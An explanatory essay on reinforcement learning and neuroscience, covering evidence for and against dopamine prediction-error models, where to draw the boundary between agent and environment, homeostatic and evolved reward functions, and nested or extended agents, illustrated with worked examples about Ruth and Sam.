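Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the retrospective model in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice rewards beyond those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, licking and dopamine responses to the original cue both declined. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. The original cue preceded a smaller share of all rewards in both cases, so the retrospective model seems to predict a decline in both cases. The difference makes sense if mice predict forwards. When the extra rewards are unannounced, a mouse can expect a reward even without a cue, so the original cue adds less to its expectations. When they are announced, periods without a cue are as unrewarding as before, so the original cue still adds as much.

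Jeong and colleagues reply that mice partly confuse two cues that bring the same reward, so a reward announced by cue B still supports the memory of cue A. They have some evidence, since mice that kept getting rewards after B took longer to stop licking in response to A. But their model did not include generalisation between cues, so they too had to add something to explain a result that didn't fit.

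Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, emphasise that other laboratories have often reproduced the original finding, across different tasks, species and recording methods. They argue that dopamine mostly follows a simple temporal-difference model in tasks that such a model can solve, and departs from it in more complicated ones. Researchers have dealt with many of these departures by extending the model. In 2013, for instance, an experiment showed dopamine rising gradually as animals approached a reward they fully expected, when the prediction error should have been 0. The model can reproduce this if value rises more and more steeply as the reward gets closer. Several groups have also proposed that different dopamine neurons use different value functions, which would explain why dopamine responds when a reward changes in kind but not in size.

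Dudhabhate and Costa think some findings cannot be handled this way. They point to evidence that dopamine supports learning without any reward, and that it affects how readily animals learn about a cue. They expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it. Their defence is therefore stronger for the general idea that dopamine reflects prediction errors than for the formula with which Schultz and colleagues began. But Burke and colleagues' result is hard to dismiss as a complication of difficult tasks, because a tone followed by sugar water is about as simple as a learning task can be.

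### Evidence from human brains

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mice, rats and monkeys, since researchers can measure dopamine directly in people only in unusual circumstances, such as brain surgery. *Sub-Second Dopamine Detection in Human Striatum* (Kishida, Sandberg and colleagues, 2011) showed that this was possible in one patient. *A computational approach to "free will" constrained by the games we play* describes how Zaghloul and colleagues recorded neurons in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, while people having surgery for Parkinson's disease played a gambling game. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so these patients may not be typical. A later study of dopamine in the human striatum, cited by Dudhabhate and Costa, found two errors mixed together, one about the reward people got and one about the reward they could have got. The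 second does not appear in the formula for δ.

Brain scans of healthy people often show activity in the striatum that resembles a prediction error, but the scans measure blood oxygen rather than dopamine. Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016), in *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, say that nobody had previously compared the two signals in humans. Their own comparison was indirect, because the scans came from one group and the dopamine measurements from another, of Parkinson's patients, who did the same investment task. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, recorded electrical activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in people with epilepsy and did not find a single signal with all the features of a reward prediction error. Electrical activity is not a direct measure of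 dopamine either, so the result does not refute the hypothesis that dopamine signals a reward prediction error.

The evidence for the newer proposals bears even less directly on people. The experiments on action prediction errors and on the gap between rewards used mice. Monkeys have dopamine neurons connected to the corresponding part of the striatum. These neurons fire before eye movements to the opposite side and don't respond to differences in reward, as Greenstreet and colleagues would expect, but earlier researchers interpreted the firing as a response to what the monkeys saw. Jeong and colleagues report preliminary data in which people who received cocaine in a treatment setting used less of it over the following year. They call for controlled trials, and the data could have several explanations besides retrospective learning.

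### Several learners, and perhaps a different rule

The animal evidence counts against the idea that a single reward-learning component trains everything an animal does. Mice have at least two dopamine signals that drive different kinds of learning in different parts of the striatum, and one of them is unaffected by reward. Human brains are likely to have a similar division, since mammals share much of this anatomy and a mixture of processes explains people's mistakes in Collins's experiments well. However, nobody has demonstrated the division as directly in people.

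It is less clear which algorithm the reward-sensitive part uses. Both sides accept that dopamine there depends on what the animal expected and affects what it learns. The result about gaps between rewards rules out the simple temporal-difference rule, which takes a fixed step after each pairing. The correct rule might be a modified temporal-difference rule or a retrospective one, but Qian's experiment is a good reason not to choose the retrospective one yet. If the retrospective rule is right, animals would still use past rewards to predict future ones, but they would store which events go together as well as values. That would be closer to model-based reinforcement learning than to the model-free kind usually associated with dopamine.

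For the mechanism reading, having several learners matters more than the exact learning rule. Suppose Ruth has both of the systems that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice, and her usual café starts serving bad coffee. The system that learns from reward would gradually turn her away from the café, while the system that learns from repetition would strengthen her tendency to go there with each visit. A model with one reward and one policy could still describe where she ends up going, but not what is happening in her brain.

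## Is the agent the whole person or a part of the person?

If one system in Ruth's brain learns from reward and another learns from repetition, the reinforcement learning agent may be only part of her. Possible agents include her whole body, her brain and a single brain circuit. Most people would probably draw the agent's boundary at her skin, but reinforcement learning researchers usually draw it further in.

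### The rule of arbitrary control

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of the environment. Its general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside the agent. Ruth's hand usually does what she wants, but it won't grip a cup when it has gone numb. Her action is therefore the command to grip, and the movement of her hand is part of the environment's response. The boundary marks the limit of absolute control, but the agent's knowledge can extend further, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

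The rule also puts the calculation of reward outside the agent, even though that calculation presumably happens inside the body. Reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to set the reward at will. If Ruth could give herself a reward of 1 whenever she liked, she would have no reason to go out for coffee or to learn where the good coffee is.

Applied strictly, the rule removes much more than this. Here are five parts of Ruth that affect which café she ends up in:

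| Part of Ruth | What she cannot do | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Her hand | make it grip when it is numb | opens the café door |
| A craving for something sweet | switch it off | makes a café with cakes more rewarding |
| A memory of a bad cup | forget it at will | lowers her estimate of the café that served it |
| A habit of turning left at the corner | drop it overnight | takes her to her usual café |
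| A synapse, the junction between two neurons | set its strength | stores a tiny part of the memory or the habit |

Ruth can influence all five. She can dull the craving by eating breakfast, and weaken the habit by taking another street for a month. But she can also influence the café by complaining, so being able to influence something isn't enough to make it part of the agent. She also can't change her learned values at will. If she has come to expect 0.875 from her usual café, she can't just decide to expect 0.2. Taken literally, the rule puts her memories, habits and values in the environment, and leaves an agent with nothing to base its commands on.

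The best reply starts from the reason for the rule, which is that an agent able to set its own reward would have no task left. Being able to set its own values would not remove the task. Suppose Ruth could raise the value of the worst café in town to 100. She would go there, drink bad coffee and get a reward of 0. Estimates are useful only if they are accurate, so she would gain nothing by changing them at will, and we don't have to put them out of her reach to preserve the task. Besides, the agent is whatever selects the actions, and Ruth's values, memories and habits select hers. On this reply, the rule applies to whatever exchanges signals with the parts that select actions, not to those parts themselves. Her hand and her craving are then outside the agent, while the memory, the habit and the synapse are inside.

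This stops the agent from shrinking to nothing only if we have already said which choice we are studying. If the agent is the part of Ruth that plans her week, her habit of turning left is something she has to plan around, like a one-way street, so it belongs outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows the boundary to lie in different places for different purposes, and says that in practice choosing the states, actions and rewards of a particular task determines where it lies. An engineer can choose a task for a robot, but nobody chose one for Ruth, so on the mechanism reading we have to find out what in her learns from reward and what supplies it.

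### A learner inside the animal

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that we should think of the agent as the component of an animal that handles reward-based learning, not as the entire animal. The world beyond the skin is this component's external environment, and the rest of the body is its internal environment. The agent makes decisions, which the muscles turn into movements. Some of its actions, such as releasing a hormone, take place entirely inside the body.

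The internal environment also contains a critic, which turns the current state into a reward. When Ruth drinks a good cup of coffee, her tongue sends signals to her brain, and a critic somewhere in her nervous system converts them into a number that the agent receives. Barto calls this number a reward signal, because neuroscientists tend to use "reward" for the coffee itself. The same coffee can produce a large reward signal on one day and a small one on another, and a pleasant memory can produce one without any coffee.

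So all reward signals come from inside the animal, even when it is working for money or praise. Psychologists distinguish between doing something for an external reward, such as a prize, and doing it for its own sake. Barto concludes that the difference can't be that one kind of reward signal comes from outside the animal.

Many reinforcement learning agents contain a second critic, which Barto calls the adaptive critic, that learns to predict future reward. When Ruth is on the corner near her café, the critic in her internal environment has no coffee to respond to, but her adaptive critic has learned to predict that coffee will soon follow. Barto puts the adaptive critic inside the agent and the other critic outside. If the dopamine signals in the last section are temporal-difference errors, they combine information from both critics.

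Barto's proposal is harder to apply if Ruth also has a system that learns from repetition, because the component that learns from reward then doesn't select all her actions. We could count both systems as the agent, but then some of its learning wouldn't depend on reward. Or we could keep Barto's component as the agent and put the repetition system in its environment, where it would sometimes replace the agent's decision with whatever Ruth usually does. The agent would then learn only from reward, but it wouldn't fully control where Ruth goes.

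### Hunger as part of the state

Since the environment has an internal and an external part, so does its state:

s = (s_internal, s_external)

For Ruth at the counter, the external part might be the queue and the cakes on display, and the internal part her blood sugar and tiredness. A 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto describes, shows why a model of an animal needs both. Rats learned to run along an alley to reach food, and those trained hungry consistently ran faster than those trained well fed. Mollenauer trained a third group hungry, then tested them when they were well fed. They ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that food is less rewarding on a full stomach.

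Suppose a rat is a model-free learner whose state is only its place in the alley. Once full, it would still run as fast as before until it had eaten while full, because only receiving a smaller reward could lower its stored values.

Adding hunger to the state allows for the result but doesn't fully explain it. A rat trained only while hungry has never been in the state "full, at the start of the alley", so it has no learned value for that state. It needs some way to adjust what it learned while hungry and apply it when full. Barto cites a proposal by the psychologists Bindra and Toates, in which motivation is the product of an internal state and the attraction of the object. If the food has an attraction of 1 and hunger falls from 1 to 0.3, motivation immediately falls to 0.3. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* develops a related idea, in which the body's condition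 adjusts values that the brain has already learned.

Another possible explanation is that hunger makes rats more energetic, whatever they have learned. A later experiment by Robinson and Berridge is harder to explain this way. Each time a certain lever appeared, their rats got a squirt of intensely salty water, and they learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever appeared again, the rats approached and nibbled it, although it had never come with anything they liked. Extra energy might have made them avoid the lever faster, but it would not have made them approach it.

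A learner that could learn about rewards only by receiving them could not have done this. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety and neuroscience researcher, explains it by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up most of the brain's volume and gets its contents from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes largely specify. It monitors the body and supplies reward, among other signals. On this account, the rats' learning subsystem predicts a salty taste when the lever appears. The steering subsystem detects that the body lacks salt, so it now rewards the idea of approaching the lever.

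Byrnes's boundary is in much the same place as Barto's, with reward coming from inside the skull but outside the learner. However, Byrnes's learner is much larger than a circuit in the striatum. It would contain Ruth's memories, her plans and her knowledge of the city, which is nearly everything she would call her mind. His view that the learning subsystem starts out almost empty is controversial, since many developmental psychologists think infants are born with some knowledge of objects and numbers. But the boundary depends instead on whether learning can rewrite the circuits that supply reward, and a brain could have plenty of inborn knowledge without being able to do that.

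### Reward as the reduction of a need

None of this explains how the critic calculates the reward. Standard reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given. Barto considers this a strength because it lets the same theory cover many different problems, but the theory leaves out most of what psychologists mean by motivation.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar close to the levels it needs. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each condition. The drive, D, is the distance between that point and the ideal one, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

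r = D(before) − D(after)

In the simplest version, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose Ruth comes back from a run 4 units short of fluid and 3 units short of sugar. Her drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. She then drinks two glasses of water, each worth 4 units of fluid:

| | Fluid | Sugar | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the run | −4 | −3 | 5 | |
| After one glass | 0 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
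| After two glasses | +4 | −3 | 5 | −2 |

One of the two identical glasses has a positive reward and the other a negative one, because the reward depends on the internal part of the state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on whether an animal needs salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explicitly counts the body's internal dynamics as part of the environment, as Barto does.

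Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. We can see why by adding up the discounted rewards. Each drive after the first appears twice in the total, once as "after" and once, a step later, as "before". If D₀ is the drive at the start, collecting the terms gives

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Ruth can't change D₀ now, so she can increase the total reward only by making the later drives smaller, with nearer ones counting for more. If γ were exactly 1, the total would depend only on her first and last drives, so she could stay thirsty for a week without lowering the total, as long as she drank at the end.

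Under the same formula, the agent can't profit by creating a need in order to satisfy it. If Ruth lets her drive rise from 3 to 5 and then brings it back to 3, she loses 2 now and gains 2 a step later. With γ = 0.9, the later gain is worth only 1.8, so she is worse off by 0.2. People sometimes seem to act otherwise, as when they go for a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner.

A much bigger problem is the evidence that ended the dominance of an earlier version of the idea, Clark Hull's drive theory of the 1940s. Barto lists some of this evidence. Animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

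Hull's followers could say that the animals had learned to like exploring because it had led to food. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to learn this, and exploration stays attractive without further pairings with food, whereas learned rewards fade. Other psychologists added curiosity to the list of drives. Robert White objected in 1959 that this stretches the idea of a drive too far, because curiosity doesn't arise from a shortage in any bodily tissue, and because animals seek out novelty, whereas a drive theory predicts that they would try to get rid of their curiosity. Some of Ruth's rewards, such as the pleasure of water after a run, therefore plausibly come from reducing bodily needs, but probably not all of them do.

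### Evolution as the designer of reward

If evolution favours whoever leaves the most descendants, it may seem odd that people want anything else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat evolution as a designer that chooses a reward function for a learner. The learner pursues the reward during its life, and the designer judges the whole life by its fitness. The best reward function r* is the one for which fitness is highest on average:

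r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a life spent learning from the reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over the environments the learner might be born into. The equation doesn't require r to resemble F.

In their experiment, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares for 75,000 steps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners vary from one life to the next. After eating, the animal is free of hunger for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness. However, the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. This one produced the fittest animals:

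| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal spends nearly all its time hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04, even though thirst does not itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, since some reward functions kept animals free of thirst for much longer but left them less fit.

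The reward function captures what is the same in every life, namely that an animal has to drink in order to eat. The location of the water changes from life to life, so the animal has to learn it, and its values store what it learns. In Barto's analogy, an animal comes to value the corner near the water because the corner predicts reward, just as evolution makes water rewarding because water predicts descendants.

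Play can emerge in the same way. In a later experiment, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave the animal two boxes, which held no food for the first 10,000 steps of its life. For the next 10,000 steps, a closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best made opening a box in itself slightly more rewarding than just being hungry. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and were ready when the food arrived. With some other reward functions, the animals opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

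A learner with unlimited abilities might not need such help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird couldn't see a worm until it was on top of it, and most versions of the bird couldn't remember where they had just looked:

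| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Moves at random | 6 |
| Best reward found | 75 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115 |

The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. With this reward, a forgetful bird searched almost as if it had a memory. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. A special reward no longer helped once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, only limited agents benefit from rewards that differ from their designer's goal.

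These simulations use very simple worlds, and the researchers found the rewards by testing thousands of candidates, which is not how evolution works. The results show that rewarding curiosity can be useful, but not that human curiosity evolved for this reason. They still answer the puzzle about descendants. Ruth can't calculate how a cup of coffee will affect the number of her great-grandchildren, so she would learn almost nothing about coffee, or about most other things, from a reward for descendants alone.

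### The case for putting reward inside the agent

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg and *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* (2025) both argue that reward belongs inside the agent. No animal has direct access to its environment, because a brain receives only electrical impulses from other neurons and has to infer what is out there. Photons exist in the world, for example, but the brain constructs colour. No signal arrives from the café labelled "1" either, so the agent has to infer the reward from changes in the world. We should therefore model whatever makes that inference as part of the agent.

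Barto could accept nearly all of this, since he also thinks reward signals arise inside the animal. But the conclusion follows only if "agent" means the animal or its whole brain, and he uses the word for something smaller. To that extent, the disagreement is about what "agent" means. It becomes a disagreement about facts if the agent computes its own reward, because the agent might then compute it badly or choose to compute it differently.

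There is some evidence that people do both. People in Molinaro and Collins's experiments could treat an arbitrary image as a reward, but they learned less well when the goals were hard to sum up. Ruth does something similar if she decides to walk 10,000 steps a day and is then pleased when her phone shows 10,000. She seems to have given herself a new reward, which an agent can't do under the rule of arbitrary control. But she has only limited control, because she probably can't decide to be just as pleased by 200 steps. If she could, she would have little reason to walk any further.

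Another argument for putting reward inside the agent is that Ruth keeps her tastes wherever she goes. If she moves to Lisbon, the streets and cafés change but her sweet tooth does not, which makes her tastes more like her policy than like the streets. Suppose she and her brother sit at the same table, and she loves the music while he hates it. If reward belongs to the environment, they are in different environments. Work on evolved rewards also supports putting reward inside the agent. Sorg and colleagues treat the reward as one of the settings that specify an agent, along with how far ahead it can plan, because the best choice of reward depends on the agent's other limits.

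Barto can reply that Ruth's internal environment moves to Lisbon with her. This reply is consistent, but his "environment" then combines things that differ between people with things that differ between places. Anyone who wants to predict what Ruth will do in Lisbon has to separate the two kinds again.

A more radical objection is that no part of Ruth, such as a circuit in her striatum, is the agent, because only the whole of her does things like buy a coffee. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that it makes no sense to say that a brain decides or believes things, since these words apply only to whole people. Some theories of what makes an organism a unified whole also imply that we should start with the whole person.

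This objection does little damage to the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, because "agent" is a technical term that covers even a thermostat. It is a better objection to the inference that if a component of Ruth learns to get more reward, then Ruth wants more reward. That doesn't follow, because she might know that biscuits give her a lot of reward and refuse to keep them in the house for that reason.

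The answer therefore depends on which claim someone is making. The as-if reading is about behaviour, and only the whole person behaves, so its agent should be Ruth. On the mechanism reading, the evidence from animals suggests that the agent is a part of the brain that gets its reward from other parts. The format reading allows either. A reward-learning circuit in Ruth's brain would not be evidence about the goals of Ruth as a whole person without a further argument connecting the two.

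### Agents within agents

A body may also contain more than one agent. Barto notes that an organism might have many, each possibly with its own reward signal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a complicated robot in which one agent makes high-level decisions, and these form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

Ruth could consist of three agents. The first chooses a café, and its reward is good coffee. Its decision, "go to the café by the park", becomes part of the state for the second, which chooses the streets and gets more reward for a shorter walk. The third moves her legs, and its reward depends on her not falling over. Each agent is part of the others' environment. When the first chooses a café, for example, whether Ruth gets there depends partly on the second, which is fairly reliable but sometimes takes a wrong turning.

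With this arrangement, the rule of arbitrary control could still hold when Ruth sets herself a goal. One agent could adopt the goal of 10,000 steps, and another could get the reward for reaching it. The second agent can't change its reward, because the first agent controls that reward.

Practice may also move the boundaries. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the division between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding. A child learning to write has to attend to every stroke and watch how it comes out. An adult can decide on a word and write it without thinking about the strokes, so writing the whole word can count as one action.

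The physiologist Harry Klopf extended the idea of nested agents down to single neurons. He proposed in the 1970s that each neuron is a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its synapses to get more of the input that acts as reward and less of the input that acts as punishment. Such a neuron's environment is the rest of Ruth and everything outside her. The synapse that Ruth couldn't set at will would then be part of an agent after all, though that agent would be a cell rather than Ruth.

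If all the agents in a body receive the same reward, they form a team. Each of them has a hard problem, because the shared reward depends mostly on what the others do, but a team that learns well will act much like a single agent with that reward. Agents with different rewards may not add up to a single agent at all. Suppose three parts of Ruth care about different things when she orders a drink:

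| What the part is rewarded for | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness | coffee | tea | juice |
| A calm stomach | tea | juice | coffee |
| Sweetness | juice | coffee | tea |

If Ruth does whatever two of the three parts prefer, she picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. Her choices are circular even though each part consistently maximises its own reward. They violate transitivity, one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues showed a goal must meet to be expressible as a reward, and no reward that depends only on the drink can fit all three choices. There is no evidence that brains settle conflicts by majority vote, and another way of combining the parts might avoid the circularity. But even if neuroscientists showed that every part of Ruth's brain maximises a reward, they would still need to know how the parts combine before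 they could say that Ruth maximises one.

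## What changes when the line between agent and environment is moved?

If several parts of Ruth could each be the agent, we need to know how much the choice matters. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on the same question about a driver. The driver's actions could be movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. They could also be defined further out, as forces on the tyres, or further in, as muscle twitches. Or they could be choices of where to drive. The reader has to say whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these descriptions, or whether the choice is free.

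### A driver with a tremor

Suppose Sam has a tremor in his hands and can drive home by a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road is worth 5 to him. The narrow road is quicker and worth 10, but one time in ten the tremor makes him hit a wall there, and he loses 100.

If the tremor is part of the environment, Sam's actions are the commands he sends to his muscles, and the tremor is one thing that can happen next. The narrow road is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the wide road is better. If the tremor is part of the agent, his actions are the movements of the wheel. One policy available to this agent is to take the narrow road and hold the wheel steady, which is worth 10.

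| | Tremor in the environment | Tremor in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 5 | 10 |
| Sam's average on the wide road | 5 | 5 |
| Sam's average on the narrow road | −1 | −1 |
| Shortfall on the wide road | 0 | 5 |
| Shortfall on the narrow road | 6 | 11 |

Suppose Sam always takes the wide road. He is a perfect decision maker if the tremor is counted as part of the environment, but if it is counted as part of the agent, he makes a mistake worth 5 on every trip. He drives the same way and gets the same results in both cases.

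Where we draw the line also affects what we would infer about Sam's tastes. He would prefer the narrow road if his hands were steady, but an observer who treats the wheel movements as his actions, and assumes that he is maximising his reward, will conclude that the wide road is worth at least 10 to him.

### What depends on the line

The same problem arises for computer programs. A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the picture on the screen before passing it to a neural network. The program runs the same way whether we count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. But Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the optimal values, which the program is supposed to be learning, will generally differ.

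We can adapt one of Jiang's examples to Ruth. Suppose she is colour-blind and her café has two baristas, who work equally often. The one in the red apron always makes good coffee and the one in the green apron always makes bad coffee. Ruth can't tell them apart, so she values a cup at 0.5. If her eyes are part of the agent, the light from the aprons reaches the agent, so there are two states, with true values of 1 and 0, and her estimate is wrong in both. If her eyes are part of the environment, only one state reaches the agent, and its true value is 0.5, the same as her estimate.

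The Bellman error, which is the average temporal-difference error for each state and action, also changes. A good cup is 0.5 above Ruth's estimate and a bad one is 0.5 below it. The Bellman errors are therefore 0.5 and −0.5 with two states, but 0 with one state, because the differences cancel out.

Sutton and Barto had constructed examples in which the Bellman error can't be determined even from unlimited data. Jiang considers this obvious once we notice that the error depends on where the boundary is drawn. Ruth's record of cups is the same under both descriptions, but the error differs, so we can't work out from the record which error is right.

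Some theoretical guarantees also depend on where the line is drawn. For a learner in Ruth's position, a standard type of theorem gives a lower bound on average reward of 0.5 under one description and −0.5 under the other. In Jiang's example the learner has only one possible action, so it gets 0.5 on average under both descriptions.

Other quantities, such as the average return of a fixed policy, don't depend on the line. We can find that average by following the policy many times from the usual starting point and averaging the totals, without saying which parts belong to the agent. This is why Sam's averages of 5 and −1 are the same in both columns of the table. The best possible return does depend on the line, because moving the line can change which policy is best.

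Many learning algorithms also behave the same wherever we draw the line. Jiang's main example is Fitted Q-Iteration, which repeatedly adjusts its estimates towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The algorithm uses a state only as input to a function that returns a number. For every cup in Ruth's record, that number is 0.5, whether we describe the input as "red apron" or just "apron". The same reasoning applies to the delta rule. If Ruth learns by either method, moving the line won't change any prediction about what she will do, as long as we don't also change how she turns light into estimates.

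The boundary matters for an algorithm that plans by going back to the same state. Monte Carlo tree search tries out many possible futures from the present state, so it has to return to that state repeatedly. In a simulated game, it could restore the computer's entire memory, including the random number generator, so that the same actions would always have the same results. Or it could reproduce only the observations and actions so far, and chance events might then turn out differently. Jiang notes that both are valid ways to reset the state, but for different boundaries.

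Jiang calls the extreme case "boundary 0". Every chance event is settled in advance and included in the state, so nothing after the start is random. An agent that could see this state would know when Sam's tremor would strike. It would take the narrow road nine times in ten and the wide road the other time, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Sam can't foresee his tremor, but we hold people to that standard whenever we call a decision bad only because it turned out badly.

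An agent that sees more can also be a poor one to copy. Suppose that baristas in red make good coffee and bad tea, baristas in green make bad coffee and good tea, and Ruth only wants a good drink. A barista in red is on duty nine days in ten at one branch of the café and five days in ten at another. Ruth's friend, unlike Ruth, can see the colours, so she gets a good drink every day at either branch and has no reason to prefer one. Ruth should go to the first branch and order coffee, which will be good nine times in ten, but she can't learn this from her friend's choice of branch. Jiang uses a problem with this structure to show that demonstrations by an optimal agent can be completely useless to a learner with less information.

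### Can the line lie outside the skin?

The line can also be drawn outside the body. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, taken from a memoir by Bohr's colleague Oskar Klein. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of what they act and observe with. If Ruth feels her way across a dark room with a stick, we might treat the contact at its tip as her observation. But if she stops to check whether the stick is cracked, it is an object in her environment. Anna Harutyunyan's unpublished essay *What Is an Agent?* (2020) notes that we could plausibly draw the boundary round the person with or without the stick.

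This should not be read as Bohr's general view of observers and instruments. He did write, in a passage quoted in *Complementarity and Scientific Rationality*, that where observation comes into the description of an experiment is "a question of convenience". But *Bohr, QBism, and Beyond* (2019) contrasts him with Wolfgang Pauli, who was willing to treat instruments as extensions of the observer's senses. On this reading, Bohr insisted that the apparatus belongs on the observed side and did not regard that as a matter of choice. His reasons came from quantum physics and don't determine whether a walking stick belongs to the agent or the environment.

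The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

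Reinforcement learning can describe Otto with his notebook either outside or inside the agent. If the boundary is his skin, opening the notebook is an action and the address is an observation. If the notebook is inside the boundary, the address is already in his agent state, and looking it up is part of how that state updates. Now suppose someone secretly changes the address and Otto walks to the wrong street. On the narrower description, he responded correctly to a misleading observation, while on the wider one, someone altered his memory without going through his senses.

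The textbook's rule that the agent ends where its arbitrary control ends gives no clear reason to count Inga's memory as part of the agent but not Otto's notebook. Inga can't forget an address at will, whereas Otto can cross one out whenever he likes, unless he has lost the notebook.

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue that being connected to a thinking system is different from being part of one. A cyclist's speed depends on the wind, for example, but the wind isn't part of the cyclist. Adams also argues that the marks in the notebook are dead symbols, which lack whatever makes a process thinking.

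Harutyunyan and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether the notebook is connected to Otto's thinking or is part of it. In simple reinforcement learning models, the value of an action is a sum of features multiplied by weights. They treat the features as how the environment appears and the weights as what the agent values. In their account, the notebook could be among the features and memory could be among the weights, and both would contribute in the same way to the fit between agent and environment.

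This is a good reason to think that a notebook can do the job of a memory, but Adams and Aizawa could agree with that. We can't tell from a product of two numbers whether both belong to Otto. Simple learning rules also treat the two differently, since a prediction error changes the weights but not the features. The formalism allows us to put almost anything inside the agent, including the notebook, so it gives Clark and Chalmers little support. Whether Otto's mind includes the notebook depends on what a mind is, and being an agent in reinforcement learning requires much less than having a mind.

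### Traces that do the work of memory

We can still ask how much memory an agent saves by relying on its surroundings. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. In the paper's example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she starts again. The folded page is an artifact in the model of her reading because she sees it only if she has already seen an unfolded one.

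Their main theorem is that any history containing an artifact, and more than one observation, has a version with one observation fewer that is just as useful for predicting what comes next:

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′)

Here H is the history, H′ is the shorter version, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Once Alice sees the folded page, she can infer that it was once unfolded, so her record doesn't need a separate entry for the unfolded page. If several artifacts let her infer different past observations, she can drop several entries.

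The theorem doesn't show that an agent will learn to take advantage of this, so Martin and colleagues also ran experiments. Their simulated agents got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each square had its own faint pattern of speckles, and an agent saw only the square it was on and the eight around it. In some runs, the shortest path to the goal was visible. The researchers varied how many adjustable numbers, or weights, each agent had for storing what it learned, and repeated every test 30 times.

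Agents using a simple form of Q-learning did better with 16 weights per action and a visible path than with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action. The 64-weight agents are a weak comparison, because without a path these agents couldn't learn to reach the goal with fewer than 256 weights. However, the path helped at nearly every size, and some of the neural networks they tested did as well with a path as larger ones did without it.

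The simple agents could also manage with fewer weights when they saw a path of random steps, a path that headed for the goal and then veered away, or a set of geometric landmarks. In these cases, they can't have been merely following a path to the goal. But "memory" is a less natural word for what they gained, because the researchers drew these paths and landmarks, which didn't record anything the agents had done. The drawings may have helped simply by making the squares easier to tell apart.

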